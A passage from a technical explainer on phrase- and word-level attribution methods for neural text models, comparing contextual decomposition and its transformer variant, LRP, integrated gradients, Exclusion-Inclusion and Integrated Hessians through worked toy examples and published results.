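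The tree can show where a wrong prediction arises. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an LSTM classified a negative review as positive. ACD gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary", both of which are right. The error appeared only when the tree joined the two phrases, which suggests that the LSTM had learned to combine them wrongly.

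The algorithm works with any method that can score a phrase, not just CD. Jin and colleagues used it with their own sampling methods.

### Does the context affect β?

Murdoch and colleagues describe β as the contribution made solely by the phrase. We can test this description on a small model, h = ReLU(g − n), where g and n again stand for "good" and "not". The output is 1 for "good" alone and 0 in the other three cases.

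When both words are present, "good" has a β of 1 and "not" supplies a γ of −1. The original CD's averaging rule gives "good"

½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(1 − 1) − ReLU(−1)] = ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5

If "not" is absent, γ is 0, both halves of the formula contain a full 1, and the score of "good" is 1. This score therefore depends on whether "not" is in the text.

Jin and colleagues object to the averaging rule because γ appears in the formula for β. This is why the phrase contributed 0.241 in the forget gate above, when it would have contributed 0.381 without the later word. The context also affects the phrase's score through the output gate. CD multiplies β by the whole gate, so if later words halve the final output gate, they also halve the score.

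CD's product rule leaves interactions out of the word scores, but its averaging rule for activation functions divides them between the words. In the model h, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The averaging rule gives half of it to each word, so "good" scores 0.5, "not" scores −0.5, and their sum equals the phrase's score of 0.

The ReLU rule of Singh and colleagues solves this problem by giving "good" a score of ReLU(1) = 1 whether or not "not" is present. But their bias rule makes the score depend on context again. In a layer that computes g − n + 1, if both words are present, their contributions are equal in size, so "good" gets half of the bias and scores 1.5. If "not" is absent, "good" gets the whole bias and scores 2.

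### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

Jin and colleagues' repair, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), averages over many possible contexts at each activation function:

new β = average over sampled contexts of [activation(β + γ) − activation(γ)]

SCD samples contexts from the same language model that SOC uses to vary the words around a phrase. It runs the network on each sampled sentence and records the input to every activation function. It then uses these recorded values instead of the actual sentence's values when it decomposes the network.

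If "not" appears in 10 per cent of the samples, "good" scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 in the model h, whether or not the actual sentence contains "not".

SCD treats the products in an LSTM in the same way. It includes the average effect of mixed products in β, whereas CD sends every mixed product to γ. In the negation model, "good" then scores 1.7, as it does with SOC, compared with 2 under CD.

Like SOC scores, SCD scores can still depend on distant words in the actual sentence. In transformers, Jin and colleagues do not split the softmax that produces the attention weights. For short phrases, they also do not split the divisor that rescales the vectors at each layer, because they assume a few words hardly affect it. They report that this improved the scores.

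### The same outputs, different scores

A network could compute negation without multiplying anything. The expression ReLU(n + g − 1) is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, just like the product ng. The model 2g − 3 ReLU(n + g − 1) therefore gives the same output as the negation model for all four combinations of words. The scores of "good" are not the same:

| How the network computes negation | Decomposition rule | Score of "good" with "not" present | Score of "good" with "not" absent |
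|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Mixed products go to γ | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU | Averaging, with the bias first | 0.5 | 2 |
| ReLU | Rules of Singh and colleagues | 0.5 | 2 |

With averaging, "good" leaves the ReLU at 0 if it is added before "not" and raises it from 0 to 1 if it is added after, so its average contribution is 0.5 and its score is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under the rules of Singh and colleagues, "good" is assigned half of the bias of −1, which leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and gives the same final score.

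As in the implementation invariance example, the scores differ because the networks carry out the calculation differently, not because one of them treats "good" as more positive. In a trained network, negation may involve many gates and activation functions, and the score of "good" will depend on how much each contributes to the negation. Comparing phrase scores within one network is therefore safer than comparing them between an LSTM and another type of network.

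### Contextual decomposition for transformers

A transformer also contains products. To compute its output for a token, each attention head multiplies every token's value vector by an attention weight and adds the results. The weights come from a softmax over comparisons between two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys.

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, extend CD to this architecture under the name CD-T. They split the value vectors but keep the attention weights whole:

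β of the head's output = sum over tokens of (attention weight × β of the token's value)

For ReLUs, Hsu and colleagues use the averaging rule, so "good" would again score 0.5 or 1 in the model h, depending on the context. They say one could split the attention weights as well, but splitting only the values was easier and gave reliable results. With this rule, a word gets no credit for directing attention to another word. If "not" doubles a head's attention weight on "good", the whole increase counts as a contribution from "good".

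Repeating such rules over many layers can make the numbers unstable, especially where β and γ have opposite signs. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by setting one of the two to zero and the other to their sum. A β of 50 and a γ of −49 could then become 1 and 0. This keeps the total correct but removes the evidence that the phrase and its context nearly cancelled each other out.

CD-T can also start inside the network, because β doesn't have to begin as a phrase. Hsu and colleagues use this to find circuits, which are small sets of components that account for much of a model's behaviour on a task. Their search works backwards from the logits:

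1. Choose an attention head, and let γ be its average output over many texts and β the difference between its actual output and that average.
2. Carry both parts forward to the logits and record the average size of β there.
3. Do the same for every other head, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
4. Make these heads the new targets in place of the logits, and search for earlier heads that affect them.

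One test of CD-T used a BERT classifier that predicts a grade of prostate cancer from pathology reports. CD-T took 1 hour 52 minutes to build one level of the circuit, while path patching, an established method, took 3 hours 37 minutes because it needs two runs of the model for each head. The CD-T circuit reproduced 46.0 per cent of the full model's logit for the correct class, compared with 41.9 per cent for the path-patching circuit, but this may simply reflect its size, since it had 30 heads and the other had 18. Random sets of 30 heads reproduced 1.26 per cent, which is much stronger evidence that the search finds heads that matter.

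Step 2 drops the sign of β, so the ranking doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit. Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to look for the heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". An earlier study had found "name mover" heads, which promote the right name, and "negative name mover" heads, which suppress it. The first round of the search found heads of both kinds. The heads found in later rounds mostly matched those in the earlier study, but the search missed one head and added others.

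### Relatives that score only words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also splits the logit, but works backwards from it. At each layer, it divides the amount assigned to each value among that value's inputs, in proportion to their contributions. One backward pass scores every word, while CD needs a new decomposition for every phrase. The drawback is that LRP's score for a phrase is just the sum of its words' scores.

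Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare the rules of several such methods in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Like Hsu and colleagues' CD-T, the standard version of LRP for transformers treats attention weights as constants, so the value vector gets the whole contribution of each attention-value product. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits that contribution equally between the attention weight and the value. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax using gradient times input, which doesn't preserve the total. ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants. It traces contributions back through the attention heads but not through the layers between them, and it reports those layers' contributions separately from those of the words.

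To see the effect of these rules in the negation model, suppose that "not" supplies the attention weight in the product ng and "good" supplies the value.

| Method | Who gets the product's −3? | "not" | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | Neither word, only the phrase | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP | The value | 0 | −1 | −1 (sum) |
| AttnLRP | Half to each | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 (sum) |

All three methods give the phrase the same score, because it is the whole text, but they differ on whether "good" is positive or negative. AttnLRP gives the same scores as IG, and LRP gives "good" the same score as leave-one-out. Arras and colleagues note that methods of this kind have to simplify the network to divide the logit, for example by treating attention weights as constants.

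### A recent assessment of CD-T

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. The lower tiers cover whether a method describes an accurate model faithfully and usefully, whether experts can check its results, and whether the results are stable and mean the same thing to everyone involved. The fourth tier covers whether the method works on many datasets, and the fifth covers whether new experiments have confirmed predictions drawn from its results.

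CD-T gets "partial" on the first four tiers and "unaddressed" on the fifth. Sanchez and Yu credit it with greater faithfulness than path patching and with working on different transformers and kinds of text. Their main criticism is that a circuit of attention heads describes how a computation flows, not a clinical reason for a diagnosis. They see no clear evidence that doctors can consistently translate one into the other.

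Yu also co-wrote the CD, ACD and CD-T papers, so these grades don't come from a competing research group. They are deliberately brief and mostly concern the circuits in the pathology classifier. The criticism about clinical reasons applies less to phrase scores, since a doctor can read a highlighted phrase without knowing what an attention head is. The five grades don't settle whether that phrase's score is faithful to the model.

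## Can the methods show which way a phrase pushes a class or a numerical score?

A phrase can raise one output and lower another, so the sign of its attribution score depends on which output the method is explaining. That output can be a logit, a probability, a difference between two classes or a grade.

### Classes, contrasts and scales

In a two-class model with a single logit, a phrase that raises the logit makes one class more probable and the other less probable by the same amount. With more classes, a phrase has a score for each. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an exclamation mark has weights of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral", so its main effect is to make "neutral" less probable. A reader who saw only the weight for "positive" would take the exclamation mark as a sign of praise.

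A contrastive score measures how much a phrase pushes the model towards one class over another. The output being explained is the difference between the two classes' logits. For example, the exclamation mark scores 0.4 for "positive" over "negative" and 8.8 for "positive" over "neutral". With removal and IG, the contrastive score is the phrase's score for one class minus its score for the other.

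The class must also stay the same throughout the calculation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, choose the class that the model predicts for the intact text and keep it fixed for every altered text. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, but a 0.95 probability of being positive once "not" is removed. The removal score of "not" for the negative class is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A program that used the probability of the most probable class each time would get 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

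When a model predicts a number, the meaning of an attribution score's sign depends on what that number measures. A phrase with a positive score pushes the prediction toward a better grade if the model grades essays, but toward harder reading if it predicts reading difficulty. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) trained models to predict either a human rating of a translation or the share of its words that a professional had to correct. A translation error should lower the rating and raise the share of corrected words.

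The sign also depends on the baseline. *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that predicts how difficult English words are for learners, with scores relative to the model's expected output. Suppose that spelling adds 1 point to one word's difficulty but 3 points to an average word's. Spelling would then score −2 for that word, even though it makes the word harder.

Contrasts also work for regressors. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for reward models, which rate a language model's response with a single number. The library splits the difference between two responses' ratings into signed contributions from the network's layers rather than from words.

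### Signs in logits and probabilities

When a model outputs a single logit, a removal score has the same sign in logits and in probabilities, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. With several logits, the signs can differ. Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, and a phrase raises A's logit from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 3. The phrase's score for A is +1 in logits but −0.38 in probabilities, because the phrase is stronger evidence for B than for A and so lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.12.

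Methods that average a phrase's effect over several contexts can give it opposite signs in logits and probabilities, even when the model has a single logit. In the negation model, the Shapley value of "good" is 0.5, the average of +2 without "not" and −1 with it. Suppose 3 is added to every logit, as if the rest of the review were full of praise. In logits, "good" still gets 0.5. In probabilities, it raises the output from 0.953 to 0.993 without "not" and lowers it from 0.953 to 0.881 with "not", which averages to −0.016. The sigmoid is nearly flat at the top, so adding 2 to the logit raises the probability by less than subtracting 1 lowers it.

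Logits are better for finding what the model uses as evidence for a class, while probabilities or contrasts are better for explaining why the model chose that class over the others, since they also depend on the other classes' scores.

### Which methods produce a sign?

Removal, IG and contextual decomposition all give signed scores for any single numerical output. IG works for a regressor because a predicted grade has a gradient, just as a logit does. A regressor's last layer has a single row of weights instead of one per class, so contextual decomposition multiplies β by that row to get the phrase's signed contribution to the prediction.

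Attention weights can't show direction because the softmax makes them all positive, and taking absolute values removes the sign from any other score. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) averages each word's scores over all its occurrences in a dementia-detection task, once with signs and once without. A word that scores 1 in half of its occurrences and −1 in the other half would have a signed average of 0, which would hide its importance, and an absolute average of 1, which would hide the fact that its direction depends on the context.

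Signed methods can also disagree with one another. For "good" in "not good", leave-one-out gives −1, IG gives 0.5 and contextual decomposition gives 2. Let m be the word's effect on its own and I its interaction with the other word. In a model like this one, where the interaction comes from a product, the scores are:

- leave-one-out: m + I
- IG: m + I/2
- contextual decomposition, with mixed products in γ: m

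The signs differ here because the interaction (I = −3) opposes the word's own effect (m = 2) and is larger in magnitude. With an interaction of −1, all three scores would be positive. With −5, IG would also be negative, at −0.5. Both signs are valid, because leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" after "not", while contextual decomposition measures its effect by itself. All three methods give the whole phrase "not good" a score of −1, so scoring the phrase directly avoids the disagreement here.

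### Exclusion-Inclusion

Maji, Bali and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusion and Inclusion*, designed a removal method to show the direction of phrases in both classifiers and regressors. Its score is

EI score = 100 × (output with the phrase − output without it) / output with the phrase

The numerator is the ordinary removal score. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, and the calculation is repeated for every class.

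For a regressor, the method first filters out phrases that it considers unimportant. Maji and colleagues took this idea from linear regression, where statisticians check that a coefficient is significant before they interpret its sign. That check requires many examples of the same feature, but the same phrase hardly ever occurs twice at the same position in a text. They therefore use the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true score:

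1. Replace a phrase with zeros and compute the loss.
2. If the loss is higher without the phrase, mark the phrase as important. If it is lower, mark the phrase as unimportant.
3. Replace all unimportant phrases with zeros.
4. Compute the EI scores of the remaining phrases in the text that is left.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the two labels in step 2, but its prose gives them as above.

The filter and the scores each need a separate altered copy of the text for every phrase. Maji and colleagues group the copies by phrase length. For single words in a text of n words, they build a matrix with n rows, each containing the text with a different word set to zero. For phrases of g words, the matrix has n − g + 1 rows. The network processes each matrix as one batch, so a 20-word sentence takes 40 batches instead of 420 separate runs. The network still has to process all 420 copies, so the time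 saved depends on how many the hardware can handle in parallel.

For long texts, they also stop extending a phrase early. The program removes one word, then extends the removed phrase for as long as the output keeps moving in the same direction. It generally stops within 10 words, even in a text of 5,000 words. But this shortcut can miss phrases whose words have opposite effects. In the negation model, removing "not" raises the output from −1 to 2, and removing "good" as well lowers it to 0. The program would therefore stop at "not" and never score "not good".

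Maji and colleagues tried the method on three-layer LSTMs. They show five film reviews from SST-2, the two-class version of the sentiment treebank. In one, the method marks "bad movie" as negative and "good actors" as positive. In another, the LSTM wrongly predicted a negative label, and they blame the phrase "no art here" for outweighing the praise that follows. For regression, they trained an LSTM on about 7,000 graded student essays and show one essay about the benefits of computers. Descriptive phrases raised its predicted grade and misspelled words lowered it. "Hand-eye coordination" counted against the essay after the student repeated it several times.

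These results are plausible, but six hand-picked texts are very little evidence. The paper has no numerical test of faithfulness and no comparison with another method.

### Did earlier methods work only for classification?

The definitions of leave-one-out, IG and contextual decomposition do not support Maji and colleagues' justification for their own method, which is that these three score only words and "only work for classification". Their EI score is itself a removal score divided by the output, and IG and contextual decomposition need only a numerical output, as shown above. Contextual decomposition was also designed to score phrases, as they acknowledge a few lines later.

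Maji and colleagues also object that the hierarchical method of Singh and colleagues does not show how a phrase affects every class. But contextual decomposition produces a score for each class, even if a paper reports only one. Maji and colleagues can still reasonably claim that earlier work on phrase scores had concentrated on classifiers.

The same group's next paper, *An Interpretable Deep Learning System for Automatically Scoring Request for Proposals* (Maji, Appe and colleagues, 2020), further weakens the claim. They write that SHAP and LIME also work for deep networks, and they apply SHAP to their own regressor. They still object that these methods score single words.

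### Problems with the filter and the percentage

The filter needs the essay's true score, so Maji and colleagues skip the filter when nobody has graded the essay. A phrase can therefore get different scores before and after a teacher grades the essay.

Even when the true score is known, the filter can discard the phrases that explain a mistake. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but the model gives it a 5 because the phrase "in conclusion" adds 2 points. Removing the phrase reduces the error from 2 to 0, so the filter marks the phrase as unimportant and the method reports no effect. A developer would want to know that the model relied on it.

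Removing some words also changes the effects of those that remain. The negation model outputs −1 for "not good". If the true score is 0, removing "good" corrects the prediction, so the filter discards "good". Removing "not" makes the prediction worse, so the filter keeps "not". But "not" has no effect without "good", and its EI score is 0/0, which is undefined.

Maji and colleagues also claim that predicting from only the important phrases never increases the loss. This can fail with just two phrases, for example if an essay's true score is 1 and the phrases, one at each end, partly duplicate each other.

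| Phrases present | Output | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Either one | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Removing either phrase reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.1, so the filter marks both as unimportant. Replacing both with zeros then increases the error to 1. Like leave-one-out, the filter fails here because it tests each phrase while the other is still present.

Expressing the EI score as a percentage of the output can also give it the wrong sign. "Not good" lowers the toy output from 0 to −1, but its EI score is 100 × (−1 − 0)/(−1) = +100 per cent, because dividing by a negative output reverses the sign. Dividing by an output close to 0 makes the score very large. The reversal doesn't affect class probabilities, which are never negative, but it can affect logits or ratings centred on 0. Dividing by the absolute value of the output would restore the sign, and leaving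 out the division would solve both problems.

Maji and colleagues built the proposal-scoring system to score companies' bids for US healthcare contracts, using 1,300 responses that averaged 5,000 words. The system limits its predictions to between 0 and 100, which avoids negative outputs. Their best model, a bidirectional LSTM, had an average error of 7.4 points. They asked experts to highlight phrases in 100 documents that would help them write better bids. Agreement with the experts was 0.85 for Exclusion-Inclusion and 0.78 for SHAP on the same kind of network.

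This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. Exclusion-Inclusion also had an advantage because it returned phrases while SHAP returned words. The system removes stop words (very common words) before the model reads the text. Many standard stop-word lists include "not", and if the system uses one of these, the model would never see most negations.

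### Testing the sign

A method can score well on common faithfulness tests by finding words that matter, even if it gets their direction wrong. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests the direction by removing the word with the largest absolute score and measuring the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. The explanation counts as a violation if the word's score is positive but removing it raises the confidence, or if the score is negative but removing it lowers the confidence. Liu and colleagues average the results over deleting the word, replacing it with the mask token and hiding it with the attention mask.

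The experiments tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The simpler models were mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. The transformers answered questions about images, so their inputs included image regions as well as words.

| Explanation method | Violations in simpler models | Violations in transformers |
|---|---|---|
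| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| The same product, combined over all layers | not tested | 21.2% |

IG was usually right about the direction in the simpler models, but in the transformers it was only slightly better than random scores. Liu and colleagues also found more violations as they added layers to the simpler models. They used a transformer only for questions about images, so the high rates in the last column may not apply to transformers that classify text.

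Attention weights are always positive, so they pass the test whenever the top word supports the prediction. Their score of 30.9 per cent overstates how well they show direction, because they can never identify a word that counts against the prediction. In a Yelp review that the model classified as negative, "good service" received the same sign as "horrible garbage".

Liu and colleagues then separated the sign of the attention gradient from its size. On Yelp, attention weights alone had a violation rate of 31 per cent. Multiplying them by the full gradient reduced this to 2 per cent. Using only the gradient's sign reduced it to 16 per cent, and using only its absolute value reduced it to 15 per cent. Like attention weights alone, the absolute-value version has no sign, so it must have improved by picking better words, which means the test measures word selection as well as direction.

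The test also treats the effect of removing a word as the correct answer, so leave-one-out would pass automatically if it used the same replacement as the test. Contextual decomposition would fail on "not good" because it gives "good" its largest score, +2, while removing "good" raises the output. That score correctly describes "good" by itself, so a violation can simply mean that the method measures something different from leave-one-out. The test covers only the top word in each text and has not been extended to phrases.

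Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and direction separately, using features inside GPT-2 small instead of words. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sentiment from these features, and scored each feature with SHAP, IG and gradient times input. Then they strengthened the features one at a time and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" in GPT-2's own output.

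For a probe with one hidden layer, the sizes of the SHAP and IG scores correlated at about 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects. With signs included, the correlations were −0.16 for SHAP and −0.05 for IG, neither statistically significant. The three methods agreed much more with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that their signs are right.

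The mismatch may come partly from the design, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2. The contrast is also an imperfect measure, since when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the contrast moved in the expected direction just 77 per cent of the time. They found that scores for individual sentences captured direction better than scores averaged over many sentences, as expected if a feature's direction depends on context.

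### Explaining text regressors

Testing signs is harder in a regressor because it has no predicted class whose confidence should fall. Shanklin and colleagues point out that signed tests would first need a rule for which changes in the output support the explanation. One option is to test the two signs separately, checking that removing positive phrases lowers the prediction and removing negative ones raises it. *AttributionLab* (2023) does something similar for images, comparing positive scores with known positive features and negative scores with known negative ones.

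Fomicheva and colleagues' benchmark has human labels for individual words but doesn't test direction. They applied IG and attention to the hidden layers of a transformer that rates translations, and checked whether a professional had corrected the highest-scoring word. For Romanian–English translations with at least one error, that word had been corrected 72 per cent of the time with IG, 67 per cent with attention and 27 per cent with random scores. Attention scores have no sign but did nearly as well as IG, so a method can do well on the benchmark by finding errors without showing that they lower the rating.

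LIME, which deletes words from the text itself, scored only 29 per cent. Fomicheva and colleagues think hidden layers work better because a word is a mistranslation only in relation to the source sentence, and the hidden layers already contain that context.

*The Inside Story* (2023) reports that errors in negation, names and numbers are hard to locate from explanations of COMET, another model that rates translations, and suggests this is because COMET encodes each sentence separately. If COMET hardly lowers its rating for a missing "not", an attribution score near zero is faithful, and the fault is in COMET.

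Recent studies of essay scoring and readability mostly don't explain the effects of individual phrases. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained DeBERTa transformers to score school essays on expression and on conventions such as grammar, with about 12,700 responses to each of three prompts. They then trained random forests to predict DeBERTa's scores from 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length and vocabulary. The forests accounted for 81 to 95 per cent of the variation in DeBERTa's scores on essays outside the forests' training data.

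Hemenway and Wolfe then applied SHAP to the forests. Between 75 and 90 per cent of the 20 most important features were the same for both kinds of grade. The SHAP scores describe a forest that imitates DeBERTa, and DeBERTa may base its grades on other properties of the text that tend to occur with these features. A student also can't tell from the SHAP scores which phrase lowered the grade.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) comes closer by removing whole sentences. It compares SHAP with explanations written by language models for ratings of teaching quality. Removing the most important sentence changed a large BERT model's prediction by 0.080 on average, and removing the top 10 changed it by 0.329. For RoBERTa, the changes were only 0.007 and 0.053. These averages measure only the size of the change, so they don't show whether the sentences had raised or lowered the rating.

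*Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026) describes interpretability work in readability research as still limited. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies IG to individual words, but in a classifier that separates simple sentences from difficult ones. Words like "and" and "to" scored near zero, and human editors had removed many of the words that the model treated as difficult.

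Reward models allow a direct comparison of signed and unsigned scores. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that rates each step of a solution to a maths problem. It defines a token's score as the change in the rating when a padding token replaces that token, and approximates this for all tokens at once by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the padding token's. It then uses the scores to divide each step's reward among its tokens when training a language model.

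Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.6 per cent accuracy on seven maths benchmarks when every token in a step got the same reward. Using signed token scores raised this to 52.6 per cent, and using only their sizes raised it to 53.8 per cent. The unsigned version did better, which is surprising because it still gives a large share of the reward to a token that strongly lowered the rating of a good step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative scores within a step don't balance. They didn't check the signs against actual replacements, so the result doesn't show whether the signs were wrong or just less useful for training.

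## Which methods can show that words act together?

Suppose a word in a two-word text has effect m on its own and interaction I with the other word. Leave-one-out gave the word a score of m + I, integrated gradients gave m + I/2, and contextual decomposition gave m. We can break down a phrase's score in the same way in a text of any length, and use this to calculate an interaction from phrase scores.

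### What each phrase score counts

Treat the model as a function of which words are present. Any such function is a sum of terms, one for each set T of words:

f = Σ c_T × (1 if every word in T is present, 0 otherwise)

For the empty set, c_T is the output with no words present. For a single word, it is the word's effect on its own. For a larger set, it is the set's output minus the terms of all its smaller subsets. The negation model, f = 2g − 3ng, has two terms, 2 for "good" and −3 for "not" and "good" together.

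Removing a phrase S also removes every term that contains at least one word in S, because a term contributes only when all of its words are present. The removal score is the sum of the removed terms.

Integrated gradients (IG) also depend on how the model behaves when words are only partly present. Suppose the model computes each term as a coefficient c_T times the product of its words' values, which run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the straight path between them, all words have the same value α, so a term with k words equals c_T × αᵏ. The gradient for each of its words is c_T × αᵏ⁻¹, which averages c_T/k over the path. IG therefore divides the term equally among its k words, and a phrase's attribution includes c_T/k for each of those words in the phrase.

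Contextual decomposition (CD) includes a product in β, the phrase's contribution, only if every factor comes from the phrase. Its score is the sum of the terms that come entirely from the phrase.

| Method | Term wholly inside S | Term partly inside S | Term outside S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | c_T | c_T | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | c_T | c_T × share of T's words in S | 0 |
| Contextual decomposition | c_T | 0 | 0 |

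For "good" in "not good", the term of 2 depends only on "good", and the term of −3 depends on both words. Removal gives 2 − 3 = −1, IG gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and CD gives 2, as before.

The removal row holds for any model, as long as a word counts as "absent" once the removal method has deleted or replaced it. Deleting a word and masking it can produce different values of c_T for the same text.

The IG row depends on more than the outputs for the four combinations of "not" and "good", because two networks can match on all four and still differ when the words are partly present. For example, ReLU(n + 2g − 2) equals ng for all four combinations. On the straight path it stays at 0 until α reaches 2/3, after which the gradient for "good" is twice that for "not". IG therefore gives "good" two thirds of the term instead of half. In the model f = 2g − 3 ReLU(n + 2g − 2), "good" scores 0 rather than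 0.5, although all four outputs are unchanged.

The CD row has the strictest conditions. The network must form its terms by explicit products, without biases or activation functions, and the rule must assign mixed products to γ. A trained LSTM meets none of the conditions on the network, so for real models this row only indicates what CD is intended to do.

### Subtracting the parts from the phrase

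If a method scores phrases as well as words, one can look for interactions between words by subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase.

| Method | "not good" − "not" − "good" | "superb, excellent" − "superb" − "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | −1 − 0 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Removal | −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

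CD gives the interaction itself. Removal gives it with the sign reversed, because a term that involves both parts counts once in the phrase's score and once in each part's score, which leaves 1 − 2 = −1 of it. Anyone who forgets to change the sign will mistake redundancy for cooperation. With IG the result is 0 for every model and every phrase, since the phrase score is the sum of the word scores. (Integrated Directional Gradients divide that sum by a length, so the subtraction leaves a remainder even when the words don't interact.)

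In longer texts, removal and CD can disagree by more than a sign. For example, "only" cancels the negation in "not only good", so we add a term of 3 for all three words: f = 2g − 3ng + 3nog. CD gives an interaction of −3 between "not" and "good", because it measures the pair by itself and leaves out the term that involves "only". Removal measures the pair within the sentence, so it gives −3 + 3 = 0 after the change of sign. This matches the effect of deleting "not", which leaves the output at 2.

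Murdoch and colleagues used the CD subtraction to look for negation in the sentiment treebank. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned it into a measure called decompositional interdependence (DI), which they apply to an LSTM's internal state instead of its logits:

DI of A and B = length of (β of A and B together − β of A − β of B) / length of (β of A and B together)

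A length has no sign, so DI measures how strongly two words interact but not in which direction. If the state were a single number, the negation model would have a DI of 3/1 = 3 and the redundancy model a DI of 1/1 = 1.

Saphra and Lopez trained an LSTM language model on Wikipedia text and computed DI for pairs of words in English sentences with known grammatical structure. DI was higher for words that were closer together. Among pairs the same number of words apart, DI generally fell as the number of grammatical links between them rose. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is one link from "questions" and two from "asked". CD receives no information about grammar, so this pattern is fairly good evidence that the subtraction reflects something the LSTM has learned.

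Saphra and Lopez also trained LSTMs on artificial sequences in which one symbol predicts a later one, as "either" predicts "or". The LSTMs learned the rule faster when the stretch between the two symbols was already familiar, but then did badly with unfamiliar stretches. DI between the first symbol and the familiar stretch was high, which suggests that the LSTMs had partly memorised the two together. Words outside A and B can still influence β, and Saphra and Lopez point out that such errors carry over directly into DI.

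### Second derivatives: Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, the method that *Explaining Explanations* introduced, gets interactions out of gradients by applying IG twice. The IG score of word i is itself a function of the input, so a second round of IG can show how much word j contributed to that score:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × [second derivative of f with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ at x′ + st(x − x′)] ds dt

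This formula is for two different inputs, and an input paired with itself has an additional term. All the Γ values, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to the output minus the baseline's output.

In the negation model, the second derivative for "not" and "good" is −3 everywhere and st averages 1/4, so Γ is −0.75. The full set of scores is:

| | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.75 | −0.75 |
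| "good" | −0.75 | 1.25 |

The four numbers add up to −1, the model's output, and the pair has the right sign. But the pair's two entries contain only half of the interaction of −3, and the other half is on the diagonal. The paper describes the diagonal entries as main effects with the interactions subtracted. This doesn't fit "not", which has a diagonal entry of −0.75 but no effect on its own. For a product of k words, each pair's entry is only 1/k² of the term, so Γ also understates interactions in larger groups.

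Integrated Hessians are most useful when the words' effects cancel out. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, the output is the same as the baseline's, and IG gives each word a score of 0, as it does for an empty text. Integrated Hessians give the pair a negative score, which shows that each word would have raised the output without the other.

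ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would detect no interactions. Replacing each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, solves this without retraining and hardly changes the outputs.

The paper compares two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and a small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, "painfully" had a negative IG score but a large positive interaction with "funny". These are single examples that the method's inventors chose.

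The numerical tests used simulated data with ten features and known pairwise interactions. According to the paper's main text, Integrated Hessians did best on all five kinds of interaction. According to a figure caption, however, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did as well or better on one kind, though it required much more computation. The paper includes no numerical tests on text data.

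### Averaging the second difference: Shapley interaction indices

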